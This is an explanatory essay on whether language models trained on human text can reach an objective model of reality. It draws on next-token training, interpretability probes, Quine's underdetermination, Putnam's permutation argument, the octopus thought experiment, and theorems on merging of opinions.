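# Can AI models trained on human text arrive at an objective model of reality?

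## The question, and what would count as an objective model

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text from the text before it. It first learns mostly from human writing, such as encyclopedias, academic articles, books and websites. People write about the same world, but they categorize things differently and make mistakes. Researchers and philosophers therefore disagree about whether this training produces a model of the world, with text as the evidence, or a model of the people who wrote the text. The answer affects whether two models trained on different texts should agree, and whether a model can correct an error that all its sources share.

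A small case shows the difficulty. Suppose a library holds two sets of almanacs from around the year 1600. The writers of one set hold, with the astronomer Tycho Brahe, that the sun travels round a motionless earth. The writers of the other hold, with Johannes Kepler, that the earth turns and travels round the sun. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* uses these two men to illustrate a thesis of Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, that what people observe depends on the theory they hold: at dusk Tycho sees the sun go down, and Kepler sees the horizon come up. The categories differ too. Earth-centred astronomy traditionally counted seven planets, the sun and the moon among them, while Kepler counted six, including the earth. Yet both sets of almanacs give the same time for tonight's sunset, and nothing that any of the writers has seen from a rooftop contradicts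 either. (The earth's motion does produce a tiny yearly shift in the apparent positions of the stars, but the instruments of the time could not show it.)

A language model trained on both sets will learn to supply sunset times. It is much harder to tell from those times alone whether the model has also learned a single representation of the solar system or two ways of talking.

### How a language model learns

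Software first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In an example from *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024), GPT-4's software splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". The network takes a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Formally, the model is a conditional distribution p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), where xᵢ is the token to predict and the earlier tokens are its context. A stage of training called pretraining compares each prediction with the token that actually follows in the corpus, and adjusts the network to lower the average of −log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁). This penalty grows as the probability assigned to the actual token shrinks.

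Much of the later argument depends on the fact that this penalty is lowest when a model's predictions match the frequencies in the corpus, whether or not the text is true. Say that seven tenths of the almanacs that contain the words "the number of planets is" continue with "seven", and three tenths with "six". Without further context, a model gets the lowest average penalty, about 0.61 in natural logarithms, by giving "seven" a probability of 0.7 and "six" 0.3. A model that gives "six" a probability of 0.99, because the earth goes round the sun, gets an average penalty of about 3.23. But if earlier pages show which school the writer belongs to, a model that recognizes the school can bring the penalty close to zero. So pretraining rewards recognizing who is writing, and also rewards knowledge of the sky wherever it helps predict what the writers put down.

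In post-training, which follows pretraining, developers train the network further on chosen examples, human preferences or rewards. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, described one form of it to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023, in which human judgements train a reward function that then produces the signal for training the model. In a second interview, Patel's *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he described another form, in which the model works at a problem for perhaps thousands of steps and the signal comes from a grade on its solution. In mathematics or programming, that grade can depend on whether the answer is right rather than on what people have written. Sutskever added, going only by what people post online, that developers now use more computing power for this kind of training than for pretraining. If he is right, "trained on human text" describes only the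 first stage of a current model's training.

Later experiments look inside the network. Each layer turns an input into a vector, a long list of numbers that is the input's representation at that layer. Distances between vectors carry information. In an illustration by Millière and Buckner, training moves the vectors for "age" and "epoch" together and those for "age" and "coffee" apart, because "age" and "epoch" appear in similar contexts. To test whether a representation contains a particular fact, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the fact from the numbers.

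### Three standards of objectivity

People who ask whether a model is objective may have quite different tests in mind, and a model can pass one while failing another.

The least demanding standard is predictive success in new situations. A model meets it if, for example, it gives the right sunset time for a date or town that no almanac lists. Such success is weak evidence of how the model reaches its answers. Astronomers who thought the Sun orbited the Earth still predicted sunsets well, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a theory need not be completely right to predict successfully.

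Structural correspondence requires the relations among a model's internal states to match the relations among the things the data are about. A table of a million sunset times, with a rule for filling the gaps, would predict well, but its structure would correspond to very little in the world. A network would meet the standard for this part of the world if its internal states varied with date, latitude and the sun's angle to the horizon as the geometry requires. Researchers often call such a structure a world model: it tracks the states of the things the data are about and how those states change.

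A model has independence of perspective if it does not depend on who wrote the data. Suppose we train one network only on the earth-centred almanacs and another only on the sun-centred ones. If the first classifies seven bodies as planets and the second six, each has inherited a perspective, a way of selecting and classifying facts that others with the same evidence need not share. This can happen even if both networks predict every sunset and have the geometry of sun and horizon right.

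This last standard comes from the philosophical idea of a description from no particular standpoint. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Thomas Nagel reaches this idea in three steps. First, things cause our perceptions by acting on our bodies. Second, the same things also act on one another and exist when nobody perceives them, so their nature need not resemble how they appear. Third, we try to conceive of that nature apart from any point of view. Nagel calls the result the view from nowhere. Bernard Williams calls it the absolute conception, and also asks that it explain how it and the various partial views are possible. For the almanacs, this means that a good account of the solar system should also explain why a person on a turning earth sees the sun go down.

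Peirce, in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), looked for objectivity in the process of inquiry. He defined truth as the opinion on which all who investigate are fated to agree in the end. For example, investigators might measure the speed of light from the transits of Venus, from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, or with laboratory apparatus. Their results differ at first but converge as their methods improve. Peirce also allowed that human perversity might keep an arbitrary proposition universally accepted for as long as the species lasts, and held that this would not make it true. Agreement between AI models may not be the kind of convergence he described, because his investigators each measure something, whereas two models trained on the same text could agree because they learned the same arbitrary opinions from it.

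Perspectival realists doubt that knowledge requires a view from nowhere. Ronald Giere set out a well-known version of the position in 2006, which Cat, in a review of *Understanding Perspectivism*, describes as pragmatist, pluralist and realist. In *Perspectival Realism*, Massimi (2022) takes scientific knowledge to be always historically and culturally situated and works out how one can still be a realist about science. Potochnik describes the book as a bridge between those who stress the plurality of science and those who stress its success. On this view, a model could correspond to real structure and still show where its data came from.

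That possibility affects how strict the standard should be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rates the chances of a non-perspectival science as fairly slim, and it would be odd to require a kind of objectivity from language models that physics may not achieve either. The standard above is weaker than Nagel's and easier to test, because we can change whose writing the model is trained on and check whether the model changes. A model could pass this test and still have a perspective shared by everyone who has ever written anything.

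### Two answers

One answer is that text records a single world, so whatever learns from text is constrained toward that world. Sutskever told Patel in 2023 that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that led to it. He argued from compression that the statistics of a large corpus are too varied to store piece by piece, and that the shortest way to capture them is to capture what produced them. For example, the geometry that generates a million sunset times takes far less space to store than the times themselves. Phillip Isola of MIT extends the argument to networks that learn from images. In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), he says that language models and vision models resemble each other because they are "both shadows of the same world". The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which he wrote with colleagues,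 proposes that such networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

The rival answer is that text records what people report, so a model of text is a model of the people reporting. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the study of systems that learn from the consequences of their own actions), defends this view in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025). Patel suggested that nothing could emulate trillions of tokens without building a world model. Sutton replied that a language model mimics people, who do have a model of the world, and that it can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Patel objected that next-token prediction is itself prediction followed by correction. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, whereas a real prediction is about what will happen in response.

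Sutton makes two complaints. The first is that a language model does not go on learning from events once people are using it. That is a point about how developers build these systems, and it leaves open what a model can learn from text. The second complaint is about what the model predicts. It bears directly on the question, and its strength depends on the text. A laboratory log might read, "released from one metre, struck the floor after 0.45 seconds." If the writer timed the fall properly, a model that predicts that number from the words before it has predicted the fall. Where people write down what they hope, or copy from one another, a model can predict what they write without predicting what happened.

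Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, built a small version of the second situation using an imaginary encyclopedia with three types of author in equal numbers. Some believe one set of propositions, some believe a different set, and some believe everything in both, including the contradictions. He generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small network on them. Each article had a single author, whose type the text did not state. Of the articles the trained network produced, 31 per cent were consistent with the first type of author, 33 per cent with the second, and 36 per cent only with the type that believes everything. A probe on the network's representation of the fifth token identified the author's type with 98 per cent accuracy on new articles. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for articles of the first type, it produced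 that type's propositions 89 per cent of the time.

The network learned to identify who was writing, without any labels, because predicting the rest of the article depended on it. It had no overall model of which propositions were true, and nothing in its data could have given it one. The experiment clearly shows that a network can learn a model of reporters, but it is a poor guide to whether such a model must be limited to that, because the authors in Andreas's data recite lists and never observe anything.

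Real writers do look at the world, and Andreas describes a longer chain that runs from the state of the world, to a person's beliefs about it and desires for how it should be, to an intention to communicate, and finally to a sentence. Representing every link would help a model predict the sentence. He gives an example from a version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model of the time, in which Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When Pat was a physicist, the model wrote that Pat would predict both to fall at the same rate. When Pat had never seen the demonstration, it wrote that Pat would expect the ball to land first, then called this incorrect because the chamber contains no air to slow the leaf. The second output distinguishes what Pat would believe from what would happen, though this is only one pair of outputs and Andreas prints failures alongside it.

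Three weather diaries from one town show how learning to model writers can also mean learning to model the world they describe. One diarist writes in Celsius and one in Fahrenheit. The third writes in Celsius but has hung the thermometer in the sun, so it reads two degrees high. When the temperature is T degrees Celsius, the diaries record T, 1.8T + 32 and T + 2, so on a 20-degree day they record 20, 68 and 22. A learner that has to predict each diary from the others could memorise which numbers go together, but it would do better to infer one hidden quantity and how each diarist reports it. The reporting habits are a model of the diarists, and that model only works with the hidden quantity, which is the temperature. Sutskever later described pretraining data to Patel in a way that fits this example, as "the whole world as projected by people onto text". *Generative Emergent Communication*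 (2025) expresses a similar idea in probability theory, treating each sentence as a sample that depends on the observations and actions of the whole society that produced it. That is a proposal about how to describe training, and it leaves open how much of the world a learner can recover from the samples.

The diaries could also share an error. If all three thermometers hung in the sun, every record would run two degrees high, in its own scale. A learner would still find one hidden quantity and predict tomorrow's entries as well as before, but that quantity would be two degrees off, and comparing the diaries wouldn't reveal the error. Other text might reveal it, for example if the diarists note that the pond freezes on days when they write "2", and a physics book in the same corpus gives the freezing point of water as 0. The part of the dispute that evidence can settle is how far one text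 can correct another in this way, and which errors survive because every writer shares them.

### Which evidence tests which standard

Philosophical arguments are relevant mostly to independence of perspective, because they concern whether any body of statements could single out one account of the world or whether rival accounts would always fit it equally well, which philosophers call underdetermination. Theorems are relevant to structural correspondence, because they can establish when the statistics of text determine the structure behind it, but they apply only to data that meet their assumptions.

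Experiments in small artificial worlds, such as board games, test structural correspondence most directly, because the experimenter knows the true state and can compare it with the network's internal states. They also test prediction in positions that are new to the network. They usually involve no disagreement between sources, so testing independence of perspective requires experiments in which the writers make mistakes, contradict each other or all stop at a certain date. Measurements of whether separately trained models become similar also test independence of perspective, though the similarity could come from shared sources as easily as from a shared world.

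Tests of perceptual knowledge, such as knowledge of colour, check whether the relations a model learned from words match those that people perceive, and whether images, video or action improve the match. Surveys of models in use can roughly check predictive success by counting errors. They can also test independence of perspective by showing whose opinions the models' answers resemble. Post-training has already altered these models, though, so a slant in their answers may come from the developers rather than the text.

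## Philosophical arguments about what a body of statements can settle

The almanacs of 1600 agreed about every sunset even though they disagreed about whether the earth moves. In the nineteenth century, astronomers measured a yearly shift in the positions of the stars, which was evidence for Kepler's view that it does. Several twentieth-century philosophers considered the harder case of two accounts that agree about everything anyone could ever observe. They were writing about human science and language, but their arguments also apply to a language model because it too works from a body of statements, and in pretraining it has nothing else.

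### Rival theories that fit every observation

The American philosopher W. V. Quine (1970), in *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation*, gave an exact account of underdetermination:

1. Take every observation sentence, meaning every sentence like "it's raining" that people on the spot can use to report what they observe.
2. Attach every date and place to each of these sentences, whether or not anyone was there to look. Each result is either true or false.
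3. Imagine a complete list of the true ones. No science could ever collect this much evidence.
4. Two physical theories can contradict each other and still both agree with the whole list.

Quine didn't derive step 4 from the other steps. He expected most readers to accept it because observation constrains theoretical terms only loosely, but he let them decide how widely it applied. Some would apply it only to the most speculative physics, while he applied it even to ordinary descriptions of ordinary objects.

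Quine (1992), in *Pursuit of Truth*, compares two theories of space, an example he takes from the mathematician Henri Poincaré. In one, space is infinite and solid bodies keep their size as they move. In the other, space is a finite sphere, and everything shrinks uniformly as it moves away from the centre. A traveller in the second space never notices the shrinking, because her ruler and her legs shrink too. Every measurement comes out the same in both theories, yet the second has a term, "centre of space", that has no counterpart in the first.

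Underdetermination does not imply that the world does little to shape our beliefs, or that texts have no determinate meaning, though it has been used to support both views. Laudan's *Demystifying Underdetermination* attributes the first use to the sociologist H. M. Collins and several colleagues, and the second to literary theorists. Two theories can fit every observation while observation rules out countless others. Poincaré's two accounts of space predict the same time for tonight's sunset, and an account that predicts it an hour later is wrong.

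Scientists also choose between theories on other grounds, usually simplicity. Quine thought that if a rival theory fits the data but is much clumsier than ours, we can reject its extra terms as meaningless. When a rival was as neat as ours, he wavered between a "sectarian" attitude, which counts only the theory we currently use as true, and an "ecumenical" one, which counts both as true. In the end he treated this as a question about how to use the word "true", and held that both theories describe the same world.

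Sutskever's argument from compression relies on simplicity too, since the shortest description of a corpus should leave out clumsy theories. But the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes the length of every shortest description by at most a fixed amount. That change hardly matters when one theory predicts better than another, because the better theory's advantage grows with the data. When two theories predict equally well, the change can determine which has the shorter description. A neural network's design and training procedure have the same role as the language. Two networks of the same design could therefore favor the same one of two equally predictive theories, and their agreement would not be evidence that the theory is true.

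A corpus contains only a small part of Quine's complete list, along with many false reports, so text leaves open whatever the complete list leaves open. No amount of text can rule out Poincaré's sphere. Observation can't rule it out either, so this limit applies to people as well as language models. Language models have the further handicap that people have written down much less than they could observe.

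### Translating someone else's theory

Quine thought that language faces a further problem, which he called the indeterminacy of translation. He imagined a linguist who meets speakers of a completely unknown language and has no interpreter:

1. The linguist can match the speakers' observation sentences with her own by noting when they assent to them.
2. This doesn't fix the translation of their theoretical sentences, just as observation doesn't fix our own theories.
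3. Suppose that A and B are rival theories that fit all possible observations. With adjustments at different points, the linguist might translate a foreign physicist equally well as believing A or as believing B.
4. Showing the physicist new data won't help, because both theories fit the data. Asking him won't help either, because the linguist has to translate his answer.
5. So it is doubtful that there is any fact about which theory he really believes.

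This goes beyond underdetermination. Even if we adopt theory A ourselves, we can still choose how to translate the physicist.

The most promising reply is to reject step 5, because a lack of evidence about what someone believes doesn't show that there is nothing to find out. Quine answered that meaning is a special case. We learn words by watching other people use them and being corrected, so he held that meaning contains nothing beyond what observable behaviour can show. He agreed with critics that his thesis follows from behaviourism, but maintained that linguists have no choice but to be behaviourists. Readers who disagree with him can still accept the argument up to and including step 4, which is only about evidence.

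Step 4 already matters for research on language models, because a researcher who uses a probe is in effect translating a network's internal states into English. Suppose she finds a number inside a network that falls steadily through the afternoon and reaches zero at sunset. She could label it "height of the sun above the horizon", as Tycho might, or "how far the horizon still has to turn before it hides the sun", as Kepler might. Both labels fit the same numbers, so the probe alone can't show that the network has learned one astronomy rather than the other. Quine warned that a translator in this position is "bound to impose about as much as he discovers". The researcher would have to examine how this number connects with the network's other states, such as any that represent the motions of Mars.

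### The same sentences about different things

A simpler argument keeps every sentence and its truth value, and changes only what the words refer to. Quine's version uses a proxy function, a rule that pairs each object one to one with another. Each name then refers to the partner of its old object, and each predicate applies to the partners of the things it used to apply to. For example, "Tabitha" could refer to the whole universe minus a certain cat, instead of to the cat.

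Hilary Putnam gave a well-known version of the argument in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), in which he shuffles, or permutes, the objects that already exist. His version is easy to check in a world with three objects and a language with three names and two predicates.

| Word | Usual interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Sun" | the sun | the earth |
| "Earth" | the earth | the moon |
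| "Moon" | the moon | the sun |
| "shines" | true of the sun | true of the earth |
| "orbits" | true of earth and sun, and of moon and earth, in that order | true of moon and earth, and of sun and moon, in that order |

This language has twelve simple sentences, three like "Sun shines" and nine like "Earth orbits Sun". On the usual interpretation, only "Sun shines", "Earth orbits Sun" and "Moon orbits Earth" are true. On the permuted interpretation, "Earth orbits Sun" is about the moon and the earth, and it is still true because the new "orbits" is true of that pair. "Moon orbits Sun" is now about the sun and the earth, and it is still false because the new "orbits" isn't true of that pair. The other ten keep their truth values too. Longer sentences built with "and", "not", "every" and "some" get their truth values from these simple ones, so theirs don't change either.

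Putnam's argument then goes like this:

1. Suppose that what fixes the reference of our words is which of our sentences are true.
2. Every permutation of the objects, with matching changes to the predicates, leaves the same sentences true. Putnam shows that this can hold in every possible world as well as the actual one.
3. So the truth of our sentences can't single out one interpretation as the right one.
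4. Adding a sentence like "'Sun' refers to whatever causes people to say 'Sun'" doesn't help, because we can reinterpret "refers" and "causes" in the same way.

Putnam had already used a form of step 4 in "Models and Reality" (1980), where he argued that a causal theory of reference would be just more theory, open to reinterpretation like the rest. He was arguing against the realist belief that a theory could pass every possible test and still be false. If such a theory is consistent and the world contains enough things, some interpretation makes it true, and Putnam doubted that anything could show that interpretation to be wrong.

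Many realists reply that something other than a sentence can fix reference. If the sun causes people to say "sun", that connection exists whether or not anyone describes it, and reinterpreting the word "causes" doesn't change what causes what. This is a good reply for people who see the sun, but it is less clear whether it works for a learner whose only contact with the sun is through the word. The dispute about grounding is largely about that case.

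### How little structure settles by itself

The mathematician Max Newman raised a related objection in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world: which pattern its relations form, and nothing about what those relations are. Newman's objection has four steps:

1. On Russell's view, our knowledge amounts to the claim that some relation among physical things forms a certain pattern.
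2. In logic, any set of ordered pairs counts as a relation, however arbitrary.
3. If there are enough things, we can always choose pairs that form the pattern.
4. So the claim says almost nothing about the world except how many things it contains.

For instance, the moon orbits the earth and the earth orbits the sun, so the orbits in the table form a chain. A teaspoon, a cathedral and a cloud can form the same chain if we pair the teaspoon with the cathedral and the cathedral with the cloud. Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman.

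Newman's objection is a problem for the standard of structural correspondence. If a network has enough distinct internal states, some relation among them will match the geometry of the solar system, even if the network was trained only on recipes. The problem can also arise in practice. Millière and Buckner cite research in which deep networks memorised random labels for millions of examples. A probe with that much capacity could learn to produce the sun's height from a network that had learned nothing about the sun, by memorising which height went with each internal state.

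The philosopher David Lewis answered both Newman and Putnam in two papers from the 1980s, "New Work for a Theory of Universals" and "Putnam's Paradox". He argued that some properties and relations are more natural than others, because the things that share them really are alike. Mass and electric charge are good candidates. The permuted "orbits" is a poor one, because it links the moon with the earth and the sun with the moon, and these pairs have nothing in common that would justify grouping them. According to Lewis, the correct interpretation of a language has to fit how people use it and also assign reasonably natural properties to its predicates. He added that this is a condition on the interpretation itself, not another sentence that could be reinterpreted.

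Researchers can follow similar advice without settling the metaphysics. They can choose in advance the relation they are looking for, such as the height of the sun, allow only simple probes, and test the probes on dates they weren't trained on. If a probe still works, Newman's objection no longer explains the result, because arbitrary pairings don't extend to new cases.

Lewis's answer requires that one way of classifying things be privileged by the nature of the world, which people who think all classification reflects a perspective deny. His view is plausible for mass and charge but much less plausible for "planet" or "weed". Much of human text is about things in categories like "weed".

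### Rival theories, or one theory in two notations

Arguments about "many consistent interpretations" conflate two situations. In one, someone speaks a permuted language, whose words refer to different objects than ours do, but she writes the same sentences and makes the same predictions as everyone else, so we couldn't find any disagreement with her. Quine likewise said that his proxy functions produce two ways of expressing one theory.

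He also suggested that two formulations hardly count as separate theories if we can turn one into the other by systematically reinterpreting its terms. For example, in one geometry any two straight lines on the surface of a sphere meet, while in Euclid's geometry a sphere has no straight lines on it. The two are compatible if we read "straight line" in the first geometry as "great circle", a circle that cuts the sphere in half. Poincaré's two theories of space can't be converted in this way, because nothing in the infinite space corresponds to the "centre" of the finite one.

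Whether an almanac counts seven planets or six is mostly a matter of notation. If we write "wanderer" for a body that moves against the fixed stars and "planet" for a body that goes round the sun, everyone can accept both numbers once they agree about what moves. Quine credits Donald Davidson with a general form of this trick. When two theories fit all the evidence but one asserts what the other denies, we can find the theoretical term responsible and spell it differently in each theory. This removes the contradiction, but the theories may still differ because neither can express the other's term.

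Whether the earth moves is a harder case. A follower of Tycho could explain the yearly shift of the stars by claiming that they sway once a year in step with the sun. The two accounts then agree about the relative positions of all the bodies, and we can convert one into the other by changing which body we treat as being at rest. This makes his theory less like a rival and more like the same theory in a different notation, but he has no explanation for why all the stars sway together. A theory that also explains the forces involved doesn't need that coincidence.

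Differences of notation between language models are common and harmless. Ramidi and Scharp (2026) point out in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* that training the same system twice on the same data gives different vectors for "cat", because training starts from random numbers. A simple transformation turns one set of vectors into the other, since the information lies in how each vector relates to the rest. A difference between two networks matters for objectivity only if no such transformation exists or if the networks produce different claims.

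Davidson argued in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974) that we can't make sense of the idea of radically different ways of conceiving the world. He started from the fact that we have to work out what people mean and what they believe at the same time. If a friend watches a ketch sail past and says, "Look at that handsome yawl," he may have mistaken one kind of boat for another, or he may use the word differently. We can decide only by assuming that he is right about most other things, such as that there is a boat and that it is moving. So anyone we can interpret will turn out to share most of our beliefs, and if we can't interpret someone at all, Davidson thought, we have no reason to say that they have a language or a conceptual scheme.

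One can object that we might recognise a language before we could translate it, for instance by watching its speakers coordinate their work. But even if Davidson is right, his argument rules out only wholesale differences. Tycho and Kepler agreed about countless things and still disagreed about whether the earth moves. Such broad agreement helps a model trained on text up to a point, because the model can check disputed claims against ordinary ones that people agree on. The argument still allows many local differences in classification and emphasis, the kind a model is most likely to inherit from its sources.

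### The octopus and the dispute about grounding

In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised similar worries about language models in *Climbing towards NLU*. They imagined two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is excellent at spotting statistical patterns. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers A's messages in B's place.

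The octopus handles small talk well. When A describes a newly invented coconut catapult, the octopus can reply that it's a great idea, because B used to say such things. But when a bear attacks A, and A asks how to fight it off with only some sticks, the octopus can't give useful advice. Bender and Koller add that the octopus couldn't pick a coconut out of a collection of objects.

The argument behind the story has four steps:

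1. A language model's training data consist only of linguistic form, such as marks on a page.
2. Meaning is the relation between form and what speakers intend to communicate, which usually concerns things outside language.
3. The training data contain only one side of this relation.
4. So the model can't learn the relation from them.

The two failures in the story have different causes. The octopus can't help with the bear because it has overheard only two people, who never discussed fighting one. Published writing covers bears, sticks and self-defence, so training a model on a large part of it could solve that problem. More text helps much less with the coconut. The octopus might learn that coconuts are brown, hairy and as big as a head, but it would still need to recognise something as brown or hairy.

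Step 4 also needs qualification. As the weather diaries showed, a learner can sometimes infer a hidden quantity such as temperature from what people write, and so discover facts about the missing side of a relation. But it can't learn in this way how that quantity is connected to the experience of warmth. Bender and Koller concede that other kinds of data, such as pictures paired with text, could make it possible to learn meaning to the extent that they represent what speakers intend. Their conclusion therefore applies to learning from text alone.

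Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reject the octopus argument entirely and deny that there is a general problem of how symbols connect to the world. They also criticize the common inference from "a language model predicts text" to "a language model just predicts text". A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton but is also money, and a model that predicts text may likewise do other things. This is correct, but it doesn't answer Bender and Koller, who give a reason for their conclusion in step 3. Cappelen and Dever concede that there is no agreed way to find out what goes on in a language model's mind, if it has one.

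Millière and Buckner clarify the dispute by separating two abilities. Inferential competence is what a speaker can do with words alone, such as give definitions, find synonyms and draw conclusions. Referential competence is the ability to connect words with things, which includes recognising a chair or fetching a hammer.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) defend language models on the inferential side of meaning. They hold that a word's meaning depends on its conceptual role, or how its representation relates to other representations, and that the geometry of a model's vectors probably captures important parts of this role. They cite as evidence the similarity between these geometries and people's judgements about which concepts are alike. But they concede the point about reference by locating meaning in relations between internal states, so they can't answer Putnam, whose permutation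 leaves all such relations in place. Millière and Buckner also question whether closeness between vectors amounts to a conceptual role, which traditionally includes patterns of inference, something like a theory in the mind.

In a reply about reference, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2023) start from the view, made famous by Putnam and Saul Kripke, that a word can refer to something because of its history in a community of speakers. Most of us can talk about tigers or Aristotle because other people met them and passed the words on. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model trained only on text has no direct dealings with the things it mentions, but its training text comes from the same community, so its words may refer in the same way. It is also unclear whether the model counts as a member of that community, because Putnam required speakers to intend to talk about the same stuff as everyone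 else, and it is controversial whether a language model can intend anything.

Even if they are right, inherited reference does little to make a model's account of the world objective. Kripke pointed out that many people think of the mathematician Peano only as the discoverer of certain axioms, which Dedekind discovered first. Those people still refer to Peano, but what they believe about him is false. In the same way, a model could refer to the planets and be wrong about all of them.

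Quine would probably have thought the question of reference was less deep than it looks. According to *Quine's Indeterminacy* (2014), he held that saying Smith's word "rabbit" refers to rabbits means only that a correct translation of Smith can pair it with our word "rabbit". By that standard, a language model's word "rabbit" easily counts as referring to rabbits.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière's (2023) account implies that an inherited history of human use may not be enough by itself. On their view, a state represents the world only if it has the function of tracking the world, which sets a standard by which it can be wrong. Pretraining seems to supply a different standard, agreement with the text. Mollo and Millière argue that training on human preferences can supply the missing standard, because people reward answers partly for being true.

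Their proposal resembles what Quine's linguist does when she tries out a sentence and sees whether a native speaker assents. Roughly the same thing happens when a model produces an answer and a person rates it. But the linguist and the speaker can both see the rabbit, whereas a rater usually can't see what the answer is about and has to rely on what she has read. Her ratings are then more human reports, with whatever errors she shares with the writers of the training text. Training that runs a program to see whether it works provides a firmer check, but only for programs.

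In *Peirce and Generative AI*, Legg uses Charles Peirce's theory of signs to identify what is missing. Peirce distinguished three kinds of sign. A symbol, such as the word "city", signifies by convention. An index, such as a pointing finger, has a direct connection with its object. An icon, such as a map, shares its object's structure. In Legg's example, someone finds a bright pink beetle and names it. The name begins as an index of that one beetle. Other people then look for more specimens, discover how they vary, and gradually turn the name into a general concept, which they can correct when they find new beetles.

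Legg concedes that language models have captured a form of symbolic meaning by learning from how people use words instead of from fixed definitions, an approach Peirce might have approved of. She denies that they have indices or icons. Without indices, she argues, nothing connects them to particular objects, and she cites OpenAI's 2022 admission that its reinforcement training for ChatGPT had no source of truth. She also argues that without icons, they don't grasp logical structure. Her evidence includes a conversation in which ChatGPT wrote that Romeo kills himself and then that there was no way to know whether he dies.

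This evidence is weaker than the theory. An anecdote about an early ChatGPT doesn't establish a permanent limit, and neither does a propositional logic test on which Legg reports scores of 48 per cent for ChatGPT and 64 per cent for GPT-4. Those models are now old, and the training with graded solutions that Sutskever described does have a source of truth in mathematics and programming. Legg limits her verdict to language models as currently built. Her point about indices is harder to dismiss, because a correct proof still doesn't connect the word "beetle" with any beetle.

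One experiment that Ramidi and Scharp describe suggests that a learner may not need such a connection for every word. Aho and colleagues gave a program a few words already linked to images, then two new words and two new images. The program chose the pairing that best matched the similarities among the words with the similarities among the images. It was right about 80 per cent of the time with 21 known links and about 90 per cent with 83, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Choosing between two pairings is far easier than sorting out a whole vocabulary, but the result shows how Lewis's reply could work in practice. Most permutations stop fitting once we compare particular relations, such as similarity of appearance, and fix what a few words refer to.

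### Consequences for the three standards

These arguments don't rule out predictive success. Quine's rival theories and Putnam's permuted languages make the same predictions by design, so a model's predictions are no less accurate if several interpretations fit it. Bender and Koller's octopus fails to predict what would help against a bear, but that shows that it needed more text.

Newman's objection undermines claims of structural correspondence only when they are vague. The claim that a network contains a structure matching the solar system is nearly empty. But an experiment could refute the claim that a simple function of the network's states gives the height of the sun on dates that weren't in its training data. Putnam's permutation argument and the octopus thought experiment raise doubts about whether those states refer to the sun, which matters for theories of meaning, but they don't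 show that the geometry those states encode is wrong.

These arguments most threaten the standard of independence from perspective, because genuine rivals such as Poincaré's two spaces can fit the same evidence and because nature doesn't settle some classifications. They count most heavily against the demanding ideal of a view from nowhere. A more modest test changes the writers and checks whether the model changes, but it could miss the problem altogether. If two theories fit everything in both sets of texts, the network's design may determine which one the model learns, and the model would learn the same one both times even though the choice is arbitrary.

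These arguments establish that rival accounts of the world can fit the same statements, but not how often this happens. Quine believed that rivals are possible even for our account of ordinary objects, though he didn't expect every reader to agree. A learner that reads about freezing ponds, thermometers and melting butter may have very little freedom in how it represents temperature. We can use mathematical proof to find out how much freedom is left, but only after making assumptions about how the text was produced.

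## Theorems about what the statistics of text determine

Mathematicians have proved several results about what a learner can recover from data, each under exact assumptions about where the data come from. The most reassuring results are about prediction. Proving that a learner will find the hidden causes of its data, or what the sentences in it mean, requires much stronger assumptions, most of which don't hold for real text.

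### Agreement about predictions

Suppose two learners read the same endless series of almanac pages from one printer, and each page gives the number of planets as seven or six. Both know that the printer chooses independently for each page, and that he prints "seven" either 70 per cent or 40 per cent of the time. One learner begins 90 per cent sure of the higher figure, and the other 90 per cent sure of the lower. Of the first 100 pages they read, 70 give "seven". That result is about 96 million times more likely if the higher figure is right, so even the learner who doubted it now gives it odds of more than ten million to one. Both predict "seven" for the next page with a probability of almost exactly 0.7.

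David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general version of this, known as the merging of opinions, in 1962. Two forecasters watch the same sequence of observations and update their probabilities by the usual rule for conditional probability. The main assumption is absolute continuity, which *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) defines to mean that whenever the second forecaster gives an event zero probability, the first does too. Then, with probability 1 according to the first forecaster, the total variation distance between their forecasts of the entire future shrinks to zero. This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any single event. So if the first forecaster's probabilities are the true ones, the second forecaster's predictions converge to them.

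The proof compares the two forecasters' probabilities for whole infinite sequences. Absolute continuity means that we can get the first forecaster's probabilities by multiplying the second's by a ratio that depends on the sequence. As observations accumulate, they determine this ratio more and more closely, so the part that still depends on the future approaches 1 and the two forecasts of the future converge.

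According to *Merging and testing opinions* (2014), the assumption of absolute continuity is essentially necessary for opinions to merge. In the almanac example, a learner who assigns zero probability to the 70 per cent figure will still predict "seven" with probability 0.4 after a million pages.

In *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*, Vovk (2007) traces the idea to the statistician Bruno de Finetti and notes that it became popular because it gives subjective probabilities "an element of objectivity". *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) presents a version of it as a betting game and gives an explicit strategy for a sceptic who bets against the forecasters. Unless the forecasters' predictions converge, the sceptic's winnings discredit at least one of them.

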